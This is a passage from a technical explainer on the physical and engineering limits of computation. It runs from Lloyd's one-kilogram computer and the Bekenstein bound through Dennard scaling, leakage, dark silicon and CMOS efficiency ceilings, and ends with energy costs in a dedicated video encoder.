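where *ħ* is *h*/2π. A litre-sized sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the Bekenstein bound for Lloyd's machine is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, 75 billion times his estimate. It is so much higher because it holds whatever the sphere contains, while Lloyd counted the states of light.

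The Bekenstein bound came from thinking about black holes. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view, so the hole's entropy must grow by at least as much for the second law of thermodynamics to hold. Yet the formula does not contain the gravitational constant *G*, as *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) points out. Bekenstein meant the bound mainly for systems with weak gravity, but black holes reach it exactly. The holographic bound is a separate limit that depends only on surface area and allows about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre.

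| Limit | What it bounds | For one kilogram in one litre |
|---|---|---|
| Margolus–Levitin, as Lloyd applies it | operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Bremermann | bits processed per second | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Entropy of light | bits stored | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| Bekenstein | bits stored | 1.6 × 10⁴² |
| Holographic | bits stored | nearly 10⁶⁸ |

The Bekenstein bound is a conjecture, unlike the Margolus–Levitin limit, which is a theorem of quantum mechanics. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), whether the bound is true depends on how one defines R, E and S. In one counterexample, there are N identical kinds of particle, so a single particle of unknown kind has an entropy of *k* ln N, which exceeds the bound if N is large enough. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2004), Bekenstein examined several such cases and argued that the bound holds in all of them. He generally insisted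 that E must cover the complete system, including the walls of any container.

### Heat from correcting errors

At full capacity, the machine's memory is a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Reversible operations need not release heat, but error correction must, because the machine has to erase its record of each error. The erased information can leave only through the machine's surface.

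Lloyd assumed that the information removed by error correction leaves as thermal radiation at the machine's own temperature. A ten-centimetre cube at that temperature can emit about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. Since the machine performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, it can tolerate about one error in 10 billion operations. Even at that error rate, it radiates 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would use up the energy equivalent of its entire mass in a fifth of a nanosecond, so it would need new energy at the same rate. Lloyd concluded that such a computer would have to run well below its maximum speed.

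That estimate is based on one bit of waste per error. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, use a stricter count, because correcting a rare error also requires identifying which operation went wrong. Errors with probability ε add roughly ε log₂(1/ε) bits per operation. At the same rate of emission, the machine could then tolerate only about one error in 300 billion operations.

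Making the machine larger at the same density makes the problem worse, because its energy, and so its maximum speed, grows with its volume, while the rate at which it can remove waste grows only with its surface area. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* therefore concludes that surface area limits all but the smallest irreversible computers.

### Compressing the machine

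Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the one-litre machine, which is ten centimetres wide. Each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or roughly 10 billion times before a signal gets from one side to the other. The machine therefore suits work that divides into many independent parts, but is poor at sequential work in which each step needs data from the far side.

Compressing the computer shortens the distance signals must travel. Its energy and total number of operations per second stay the same, but its memory shrinks, so each remaining bit flips more often. For a machine made of light, memory is proportional to R to the power ¾. Squeezing the machine to a ten-thousandth of its width leaves a thousandth of the memory, with each bit flipping a thousand times as fast. Signals cross the machine in a ten-thousandth of the time, so the number of flips per crossing falls only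 tenfold, which is a modest gain in serial operation for a large loss of memory.

Compression ends when the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, far smaller than a proton. The black hole can hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5 petabytes. Each bit takes 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds to flip, and a signal can travel around the hole in less than a quarter of that time. Every bit can therefore influence every other bit between steps, so the computation is entirely serial.

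A black hole this small evaporates almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, the thermal glow that quantum theory predicts for all black holes. Lloyd estimated that it would last 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for 10³² operations. If the radiation carries information about what fell in, as many physicists now think, someone could in principle encode a program in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation.

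Reilly and Lloyd judge error correction physically intractable for even very small black holes. The number of operations in a black hole's lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its capacity to hold the entropy from errors grows only as the square. A one-kilogram black hole would need an error rate below roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per operation. Decoding the radiation it emits may also be as hard as breaking a cipher.

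### Whether energy really limits computing speed

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that every logic operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a computer for which this is false. It runs a program of G gates on qubits, which are quantum systems with two orthogonal states. In an extra row of qubits, exactly one is 1, and its position gives the number of gates that have acted. The machine's forces let the 1 move forward one place only as the next gate acts, and back one place only as the machine undoes a gate.

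A quantum counter can be in many positions at once. Jordan spreads the 1 out as a wave about as long as the whole program, and pads the program at both ends with gates that do nothing. The wave starts entirely in the first padding, before any real gate has acted. It ends almost entirely in the last padding, so all the real gates have nearly always acted by then. A wave this broad hardly changes when it moves one place, so the complete run passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many gates the program has. The theorem limits only the time those three states take, so the ratio of gates per second to energy grows in proportion to G.

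In Jordan's design, the gates stay in order even though low energy makes the timing of each one very uncertain, because the timings all shift together. In a worked example, a final measurement finds the program complete at least 88 per cent of the time.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a simpler case. A qubit starts in a known state, and each 1 in a long string of digits rotates it 1/n of the way to the orthogonal state. The task is to name either 0 or n, choosing one that is not the remainder when the number of ones is divided by 2n. Those two remainders leave the qubit in orthogonal states, so a single measurement at the end can rule one of them out. With the same energy, each step takes 1/n of the time of a full flip. The task is artificial, and longer strings require more precise rotations, but it shows that intermediate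 results need not be distinguishable.

Neither result contradicts the theorem, but they show that it does not limit computing speed. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run. Jordan still thinks unlimited speed is unlikely. A cap on the strength of the forces between qubits might restore a limit. A cap on how densely qubits can be packed would also do so, because a gate on two neighbours takes at least as long as light takes to travel between them. At a spacing of 0.2 nanometres, roughly that of atoms in a solid, this is 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether such a low-energy computer could withstand noise.

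The basic design also needs one counter qubit for each gate, so a longer program requires a heavier machine. Jordan's work therefore removes the reason to treat 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ as an absolute maximum, but does not show how a one-kilogram computer could exceed it.

### From the bounds to real hardware

The Margolus–Levitin theorem concerns the energy a system must contain while it changes. The system need not turn any of that energy into heat, and Lloyd describes a gate that draws energy from a battery and returns it afterwards. The theorem therefore does not limit FLOP per joule of electricity.

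The quantum speed limit is also far too loose to constrain a transistor. Flipping a bit within one cycle at 5 gigahertz requires at least 8 × 10⁻²⁵ joules. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a 5-nanometre transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, over 100 million times as much. Even the Landauer limit at room temperature is 3,500 times the quantum minimum at this speed. The quantum minimum exceeds the Landauer limit only for flips that take less than about 60 femtoseconds.

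Quantum computers come much closer to the limit. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) estimated the energies behind the gates of an IBM processor from data available to any user, and found them consistent with operation near the limit. This does not make the processor fast, because the energies are so small. For three-qubit gates, the estimated minimum is about 10⁻²⁸ joules, at which the theorem requires more than a microsecond per flip.

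Lloyd's total also counts every change of state, useful or not. When two heavy nuclei collide in an accelerator, he counts about 10,000 operations on at least 10,000 bits, but the collision produces only debris. A computer has to follow a program its owner chose. Lloyd argues that most physical systems with controllable interactions can do this in principle, but leaves open whether a plasma or a black hole can.

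He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus and computes with the forces between nuclei and electrons. It would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second without any nuclear explosion. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading 10²³ bits at 10¹² bits per second takes 3,000 years.

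The memory bounds are no more useful to a designer. Bekenstein (2014) wrote in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* that his own bound is too weak to be of practical use in limiting a planned computer memory. Bounds like these are more useful for showing that something is infeasible. At Lloyd's maximum speed, a one-kilogram computer would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every 256-bit encryption key one at a time, though this doesn't rule out a faster attack using an algorithm that needs fewer tries.

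Markov derives a tighter limit from geometry. In t steps, a signal can reach only an area that grows as t² on a flat chip, or a volume that grows as t³ in a solid block. The number of operations that can contribute to an answer therefore grows at most as t³ on the chip or t⁴ in the block. Ignoring constant factors, a job of 10¹² operations takes at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, however many processors share the work.

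## The silicon chip: why shrinking stopped saving power, and what room is left

Real chips are so far from the limits set by quantum mechanics and gravity that those limits don't affect chip design. The energy a silicon chip uses depends on how much electric charge it moves and at what voltage. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, engineers reduced both as they shrank transistors, so smaller transistors were also faster and more efficient. Since then the voltage has fallen little, so shrinking a transistor saves much less energy than it used to.

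### Switching energy

Two conductors with an insulator between them can hold opposite charges, and their capacitance C is the charge they take up per volt. Each wire on a chip has some capacitance with its neighbours, and so does the control terminal of each transistor. Changing a wire from 0 to 1 means raising it to the supply voltage V, which takes a charge of CV. The supply delivers this charge at voltage V, so it provides CV² of energy. Half of this energy becomes heat in the transistor that lets the charge through. The wire stores the other half, which becomes heat when the wire drains back to 0.

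Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so a one-millimetre wire has 0.2 picofarads. At 0.7 volts, sending a 1 along the wire and then clearing it takes 0.2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7², or about 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 34 million times the Landauer limit. Halving the wire's length would halve this energy, and halving the voltage would cut it to a quarter.

Before CMOS, gates drew current even while they held their state. The move to CMOS in the 1980s cut the power of a computation more than thirtyfold, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A chip's switching power is the product of CV², the number of gates, the clock rate and the share of gates that switch in each cycle, typically about a tenth.

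### Leakage

A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. It blocks electrons with an energy barrier, but their energies vary at random, and a few always have enough to cross. The number that cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises, by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every 26 millivolts at room temperature. This voltage is the thermal energy *kT* divided by the charge of an electron.

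The threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, measures the height of the barrier. According to the National Research Council, leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold. Even a transistor whose control terminal controlled the barrier perfectly would need 60 millivolts at room temperature for each tenfold reduction in leakage. This minimum depends only on the temperature and the charge of an electron, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

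### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published a method for shrinking transistors. Engineers divide every dimension and voltage by the same factor, typically 1.4 per generation. Shorter wires have 1.4 times less capacitance, and the square of the voltage falls by a factor of about 2, so each switch takes about 2.7 (1.4³) times less energy. The gates also switch 1.4 times as fast, and twice as many fit in the same area.

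The example is a chip of one square centimetre on which a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle. The last column shows the result if the voltage stays the same.

| | Original chip | Dennard shrink | Shrink at constant voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 100 million | 196 million | 196 million |
| Clock rate | 1 GHz | 1.4 GHz | 1.4 GHz |
| Supply voltage | 1.5 V | 1.07 V | 1.5 V |
| Capacitance per gate | 2.2 fF | 1.6 fF | 1.6 fF |
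| Energy per switch | 5 fJ | 1.8 fJ | 3.6 fJ |
| Power | 50 W | 50 W | 98 W |

Dennard's recipe thus gave 2.7 times as much computing from the same area and power. Actual chips grew hotter because manufacturers did not follow it exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and raised clock rates faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. Intel's Pentium 4, adjusted for improvements in manufacturing, was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 but drew 23 times the power. By the early 2000s processors were approaching 130 watts, which the National Research Council describes as the physical limit for air cooling.

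### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage, so designers who lower the supply must lower the threshold too. Thresholds were originally around 800 millivolts. By the council's formula, a transistor one micrometre wide with that threshold leaks about 10⁻¹⁴ amperes, and 100 million of them leak a millionth of an ampere in total. At a threshold of 200 millivolts the leakage is a million times higher, so the same 100 million transistors leak one ampere, and a billion leak ten.

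Leakage had grown exponentially for decades, but it became a serious problem for manufacturers only with the 130- and 90-nanometre generations, between about 2001 and 2004. From then on they had to balance leakage against switching energy, and the National Research Council puts the best compromise at a leakage power of about 30 per cent of the switching power. The supply voltage has since fallen only from a little over one volt to about 0.7 volts, whereas nine further generations of Dennard scaling would have taken it below 0.1 volts.

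Cooling the chip makes the barrier more effective, but refrigeration usually takes more energy than it saves. Manufacturers reduced leakage much more in the 2010s by switching from flat transistors to the FinFET, in which the current flows through a raised fin with the control terminal on three sides. This cut leakage by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, NVIDIA's Hopper GPU, would waste 520 of its 700 watts if its 80 billion transistors were flat and each leaked 10 nanoamperes. Because of the FinFET, forecasts from the early 2000s that leakage would soon dominate a processor's power turned out wrong. But the FinFET only brings the transistor closer to the minimum of 60 millivolts per factor of ten in current, so it did not allow the voltage to resume its old rate of decline.

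### Dark silicon

The chip in the last column of the table needs 98 watts. If its cooling can remove only 50 watts, about half of the chip can run at full speed. The rest must stay off, and engineers call it dark silicon. The National Research Council made this calculation in 2011 and found that a new generation would bring a speedup of 1.4 times, compared with nearly 3 times under Dennard scaling.

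The effect compounds, so after four generations at constant voltage and rising clock rates, the same power would run only a sixteenth of the chip. If the clock rate stayed the same, each gate would use less power, and about a quarter of the chip could run.

Manufacturers responded by keeping clock rates to a few gigahertz, where they have stayed for two decades, and by devoting much of the extra area to memory, which uses less power than logic. They have also let chips use more power, which liquid cooling makes possible. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA raised the power rating of its Rubin GPU from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to allow higher clock rates and memory bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the printing equipment allows. If each is about the size of the H100's die, Rubin gives off about 140 watts per square centimetre,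 including the heat from its memory, compared with 86 for the H100.

Dark silicon also makes specialised circuits easier to justify. A designer who can't power the whole chip at once loses little by giving part of it to circuits that do one job efficiently and are off the rest of the time.

### Koomey's law

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported that computations per joule had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey looked at the later years separately and found that progress had slowed after 2000, which he attributes to the end of Dennard scaling.

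Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, measured how the energy efficiency of supercomputers changed from 2008 to 2023. Their data covered 9,682 machines, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. AI chips have improved somewhat faster, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

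| Source | Machines | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey | Computers since the 1940s | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Koomey | Computers after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Prieto and colleagues | Supercomputers, 2008 to 2023 | 2.29 years | 21-fold |
| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips | about 2 years | 29-fold |

Gains in supercomputer efficiency have recently stalled. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by efficiency at 64-bit precision. The leader in TOP500 (2024) achieved 72.7 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, and the leader in TOP500 (2026), published in June, achieved 73.3 × 10⁹. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the ten most efficient machines were still the same in November. At the rate Prieto and colleagues measured, efficiency should have risen by 83 per cent in two years.

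Both leaders use the same NVIDIA chip, the GH200. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) relays the list's explanation that AI companies are buying up the components and that the technology itself has not slowed. Another reason may be that the newest AI chips offer little to users who need 64-bit arithmetic. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reproduces a table in which NVIDIA rates Rubin at 33 × 10¹² 64-bit FLOP per second. At 2,300 watts, that is 14 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, a fifth of the record, although software can also combine low-precision results into high-precision ones.

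### A ceiling for CMOS

To find out how far efficiency could still rise, Ho and colleagues asked what an ideal CMOS chip would spend on one 4-bit FLOP. They added the energy of switching the transistors to the energy of charging the wires:

E = QS + cLWV²

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range of values that an extremely efficient chip might reach. The middle values here are geometric means, so each is as many times larger than the bottom of its range as it is smaller than the top.

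| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| S, switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| c, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 48.7 nm |
| W, wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

Ho and colleagues took the energy per switch to be 10 to 100 times the thermal energy of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so that switches would work reliably. They also assumed that the chip turns all the switching energy into heat, as present chips do.

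The estimate of the number of switches starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. This design needs 368 transistors, which the estimate rounds down to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can share some parts. If a tenth of these switch in each cycle, one FLOP takes 30 switches. The upper end of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, all of them switching.

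The tenfold allowance comes from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 50,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The extra transistors are for control, speed and reliability. More specialised chips have less of this overhead.

Wire capacitance per metre has hardly changed since at least 2007. Thinner wires have higher resistance, which slows the signal, and better insulation could lower the capacitance by at most a factor of four. The bottom of the range assumes a tenfold reduction, which Ho and colleagues themselves call optimistic. They estimated wire length as five times the transistor spacing and assumed at least one wire per switch.

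A transistor can in theory switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex circuits. Tests on a 16-bit multiplier suggest that leakage makes going below about 0.2 volts counterproductive, and other researchers consider 0.5 volts the practical minimum.

With the middle values, the transistors take 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300, or 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The wires take 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 48.7 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.06, or 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. One FLOP therefore needs about 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

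Ho and colleagues repeated this calculation with many random sets of values from the same ranges. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. This is about half the figure for the middle values, because in most random sets one of the two terms in the sum is much larger than the other. At the ceiling, each 4-bit FLOP would still release about 74,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit for one bit.

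The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so Ho and colleagues divided their 4-bit estimate by 16 to get a comparable 16-bit ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. That is about 200 times what the H100 achieves, which is about 1.4 × 10¹². They interpret this as a 50 per cent chance that progress will stop before a 200-fold improvement.

### How firm the ceiling is

The ranges are so wide that the wires alone would allow 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule with the most favourable values and only 2.4 × 10¹³ with the least favourable. The final estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling five times higher or lower would be unsurprising.

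The need to avoid errors narrows the range for Q. An electron crosses a barrier of height E by chance with a probability of about e^(−E/*kT*) per attempt. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, each of which gives an electron one chance to cross every nanosecond. For the chip to make only about one error a year, the barrier must be about 63 *kT* high, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This rules out more than half of the range for Q, measured on a logarithmic scale, unless the chip can correct its errors.

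The wires matter more. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, from which Ho and colleagues took several of their pessimistic values, wire capacitance does not fall for 15 years, transistor spacings give wires of 190 nanometres, and the supply is 0.6 volts. With these values and 300 wires per FLOP, each FLOP takes 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, nearly all of it in the wires, and the ceiling falls to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. The estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ therefore depends on large improvements in wires and voltage that the industry did not expect.

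Ho and colleagues divided by 16 because they assumed that the energy of a FLOP grows with the square of the precision. Long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so four times as many digits mean 16 times as many steps. Chips do not follow this rule closely. On AMD's MI355X, the peak rate only doubles each time the precision halves, so the chip can do four times as many 4-bit FLOPs per second as 16-bit ones. On Rubin the ratio is 8.75, but this partly reflects NVIDIA's priorities. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA doubled the width of the matrix circuits for 4 and 8 bits and left it unchanged for 16. If energy grew in proportion to precision, the ceiling at 16 bits would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, or about 840 times the H100's efficiency.

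The model also leaves out memory, since it counts only the wires within the arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules. A chip at the ceiling would have to use each 4-bit number about 94,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as fetching it, so the estimate is too optimistic for any real program. But it covers only digital chips that discard their switching energy, so it sets no limit for reversible or analogue hardware, or for chips that compute inside their memory.

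*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), a review of chips that imitate nerve cells, gives a much lower ceiling on efficiency. It puts typical estimates of the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation. One of its two sources is Ho and colleagues, but their ceiling corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16. They do give figures of about 100 femtojoules, such as up to 100 for switching a gate and 150 for a 16-bit FLOP, but these describe existing hardware, not limits. The review doesn't state a precision, but its figure cannot be the minimum at 4 bits, because Rubin's rated performance already works out at 66 femtojoules per FLOP.

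### The chips of 2026 against the ceiling

The next table uses the square rule to compare two current chips with the ceiling at equal precision. The Rubin figures assume 2,300 watts. They don't count skipped multiplications by zero, since NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* marks the corresponding 4-bit and 8-bit rates as dense.

| Precision | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | MI355X | Gap | Rubin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
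| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹² | 650-fold | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹² | 330-fold | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150-fold |
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 160-fold | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |

At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 23 per cent more efficient than the H100, which dates from 2022. It is also less efficient than Meta's MTIA, an accelerator that Epoch AI credited in 2024 with up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at that precision. Nearly all of NVIDIA's recent efficiency gains have come at 8 and 4 bits. AI developers benefit from these gains as long as their models tolerate such low precision, but there is little precision left to remove below 4 bits.

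The gap is almost the same for a complete data centre, based on listed performance. NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit training FLOP per second for its 100-megawatt site, which is 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The per-second figure is the peak rate of one GPU multiplied by 40,000.

If efficiency at 4 bits kept rising by 40 per cent a year, Rubin's successors would reach the ceiling in about 17 years. With the roadmap's values for wires and voltage, Rubin is within a factor of 16 of the ceiling, and its successors would reach it in about eight years at the same rate.

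### Heat at maximum density

Engineers could pack even ideal switches only so closely. In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003) considered the simplest possible switch, a single electron in one of two wells with a barrier between them. If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2 high, the electron crosses by chance half the time and the two states can no longer be told apart, so this is the lower limit on the barrier's height.

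Quantum mechanics then limits how small and fast the switch can be. By the uncertainty principle, an electron with an energy *E* of *kT* ln 2 needs a space of at least *ħ*/√(2*mE*), where *m* is its mass. This is about 1.5 nanometres, so 4.7 × 10¹³ switches fit into a square centimetre. The shortest switching time is *ħ*/*E*, or 0.037 picoseconds. If every switch released 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules in that time, the chip would give off 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre. Electrons can also tunnel through a barrier only a few nanometres wide, so the barrier has to be higher than *kT* ln 2. With this correction, Zhirnov and colleagues arrived at 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre.

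The surface of the Sun emits about 6,000 watts per square centimetre, roughly a thousandth of that. Zhirnov and colleagues cite an ultimate limit of about 1,000 watts per square centimetre for cooling silicon chips with a flowing liquid, and an experiment that reached 790. They consider several hundred achievable in practice. *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata* (2006) gives a less extreme example, in which molecular switches one nanometre across each release 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) 100 billion times a second. These switches would still give off 160,000 watts per square centimetre.

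Designers must therefore trade density against speed. To stay within 1,000 watts, the fully packed chip would have to slow from 27 trillion switches per second to about 7 billion, even if each switch used only *kT* ln 2 of energy. At the 63 *kT* that reliable operation requires, the rate falls to about 80 million per second, slower than a personal computer of the late 1990s. Rubin runs at 2.4 gigahertz, but its transistors are about 2,000 times less dense.

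Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that replacing silicon transistors with other electron switches, such as ones made from carbon nanotubes, would not improve computing much, because the new switches would have the same limit on heat removal. Their conclusion holds for any switch that turns all its barrier energy into heat each time it operates.

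## A video encoder: why a dedicated circuit uses less energy than a processor

A chip's efficiency depends on the energy of each switch and on how many switches it makes for each useful operation. A processor makes far more switches per operation than a circuit designed for one job. In 2010 Rehan Hameed, Mark Horowitz and colleagues used video compression to work out where the extra energy goes. They started with a general processor, added hardware for the task in stages, and recorded how much energy each stage saved.

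### Turning a processor into an encoder

H.264 is a standard format for compressed video. An encoder saves space by describing each block of 16 × 16 pixels as a copy of a similar block in another frame, plus corrections. To find the best match, it slides the block over part of that frame, subtracts the pixels at each position and adds up the sizes of the differences. It then refines the match to a fraction of a pixel. Later stages compute the corrections, and the last stage packs everything into as few bits as possible.

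The starting design had four simple processors. They executed 8.6 billion instructions for each frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, or about 9,300 per pixel. Each instruction used roughly 140 picojoules, so one frame took 1.2 joules, about 500 times as much as a dedicated encoder needs. At 30 frames per second, the processors would use 36 watts and the dedicated circuit 0.07 watts. The processors would also need 500 times as much chip area as the dedicated circuit to work as fast.

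This starting point was not unusually wasteful. Highly optimised software on an Intel Pentium 4 also used over 500 times the energy of a dedicated encoder, even with shortcuts that made its compression 20 per cent worse. But Hameed and colleagues chose H.264 partly because dedicated circuits encode it so efficiently, so most other programs would show a smaller gap.

The first changes were general enough for many programs to use. New instructions applied one operation to 8 to 18 numbers at once, and each processor could start two or three operations per cycle. Fusing common sequences of operations into single instructions cut energy use by less than a factor of two. Together these changes cut it almost tenfold. Overhead still accounted for about 90 per cent of the remaining energy, because subtracting two 8-bit pixels takes so little.

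The next design used hardware built only for video encoding. For the block search, an array computes 256 pixel differences in one cycle and adds them immediately, so it never has to store the separate differences. Special storage feeds the array and can shift the whole comparison image by one pixel in any of four directions, also in one cycle. An ordinary processor would need many instructions to load and move those pixels. The refinement stage, which estimates values between pixels from six neighbours, uses a row of six storage cells. Each new pixel shifts the others along, and all six cells feed a single multiply-and-add circuit.

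| Design | Energy per frame | Multiple of the dedicated encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Four general processors | 1.2 J | 500 |
| With parallel and fused instructions | 0.12 J | 50 |
| With custom storage and instructions | about 7 mJ | 3 |
| Dedicated encoder | 2.4 mJ | 1 |

The last stage of encoding gained least because it packs bits one after another, and each step depends on the one before, so parallel units hardly help. This stage used only 1.7 per cent of the original energy, but leaving it unchanged would have limited the total saving to a factor of 59. The researchers redesigned it around a few special instructions and cut its energy eightfold. It still used about as much energy as the entire dedicated encoder, which accounts for a good part of the remaining gap.

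### The energy of an instruction

A processor usually reads its instructions and operands (the numbers the instructions apply to) from a cache, a small memory on the chip. In the study's starting design, the arithmetic units used about a twentieth of the energy, and even much of their work was overhead, such as calculating the next pixel's memory address.

*Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), by Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, gives the energy used by individual steps on a 45-nanometre chip. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) uses one of these figures to explain the design of Google's AI chips, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) repeats several others. The instruction overhead in the table comes from *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist.

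| Step, at 45 nanometres | Picojoules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | Horowitz |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | Horowitz |
| Floating-point operation | 0.4 to 3.7 | Horowitz |
| Cache read | 10 to 100 | Horowitz |
| Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands | 30 | Dally |
| Reading 64 bits from main memory | 1,300 to 2,600 | Horowitz |

An 8-bit addition thus takes a thousandth of the energy of the instruction that triggers it, and less than a forty-thousandth of the energy of a read from main memory. Multiplication takes more energy than addition, but still far less than the instruction or the memory read. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives 0.18 picojoules for a 16-bit addition and 0.62 for a multiplication, also at 45 nanometres. Its figure for addition is higher than Horowitz's for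 a 32-bit addition, presumably because the circuits differ, so these figures are good only for rough ratios.

Memory takes so much energy because the data has to travel. According to Dally, adding two numbers takes about as much energy as moving them 10 micrometres along a wire. Moving them 28 millimetres, roughly the width of a large chip, takes about as much energy as 2,800 additions. So fetching a word from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits takes 5 picojoules, while fetching one from a large memory elsewhere on the chip takes 50, and fetching one from a separate memory chip takes 640.

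Newer manufacturing has not closed the gap. Between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, the energy of a 32-bit integer addition fell from 0.1 to 0.03 picojoules, according to Lee and Bruck. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports that the energy use of on-chip memory improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times. It reports a 6.3-fold improvement for main memory, whereas Lee and Bruck find none for ordinary memory modules, which still take 1,300 picojoules per read. The difference is probably due to the type of memory, since Lee and Bruck give 250 to 450 picojoules for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor.

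### Energy per useful operation

These costs combine into a simple formula:

E = A + C/N + D

A is the energy of the arithmetic, C is the energy of fetching and controlling one instruction, N is the number of useful operations each instruction performs, and D is the energy of moving data per operation.

For subtracting one 8-bit pixel from another, A is Horowitz's 0.03 picojoules and C is Dally's 30 picojoules. A read from a small cache takes 10 picojoules and delivers 64 bits, or eight pixels. A scalar design, which handles one number per instruction, uses one of those pixels, so D is 10 picojoules. A wide design performs 16 operations per instruction and uses all eight, so D is 1.25 picojoules.

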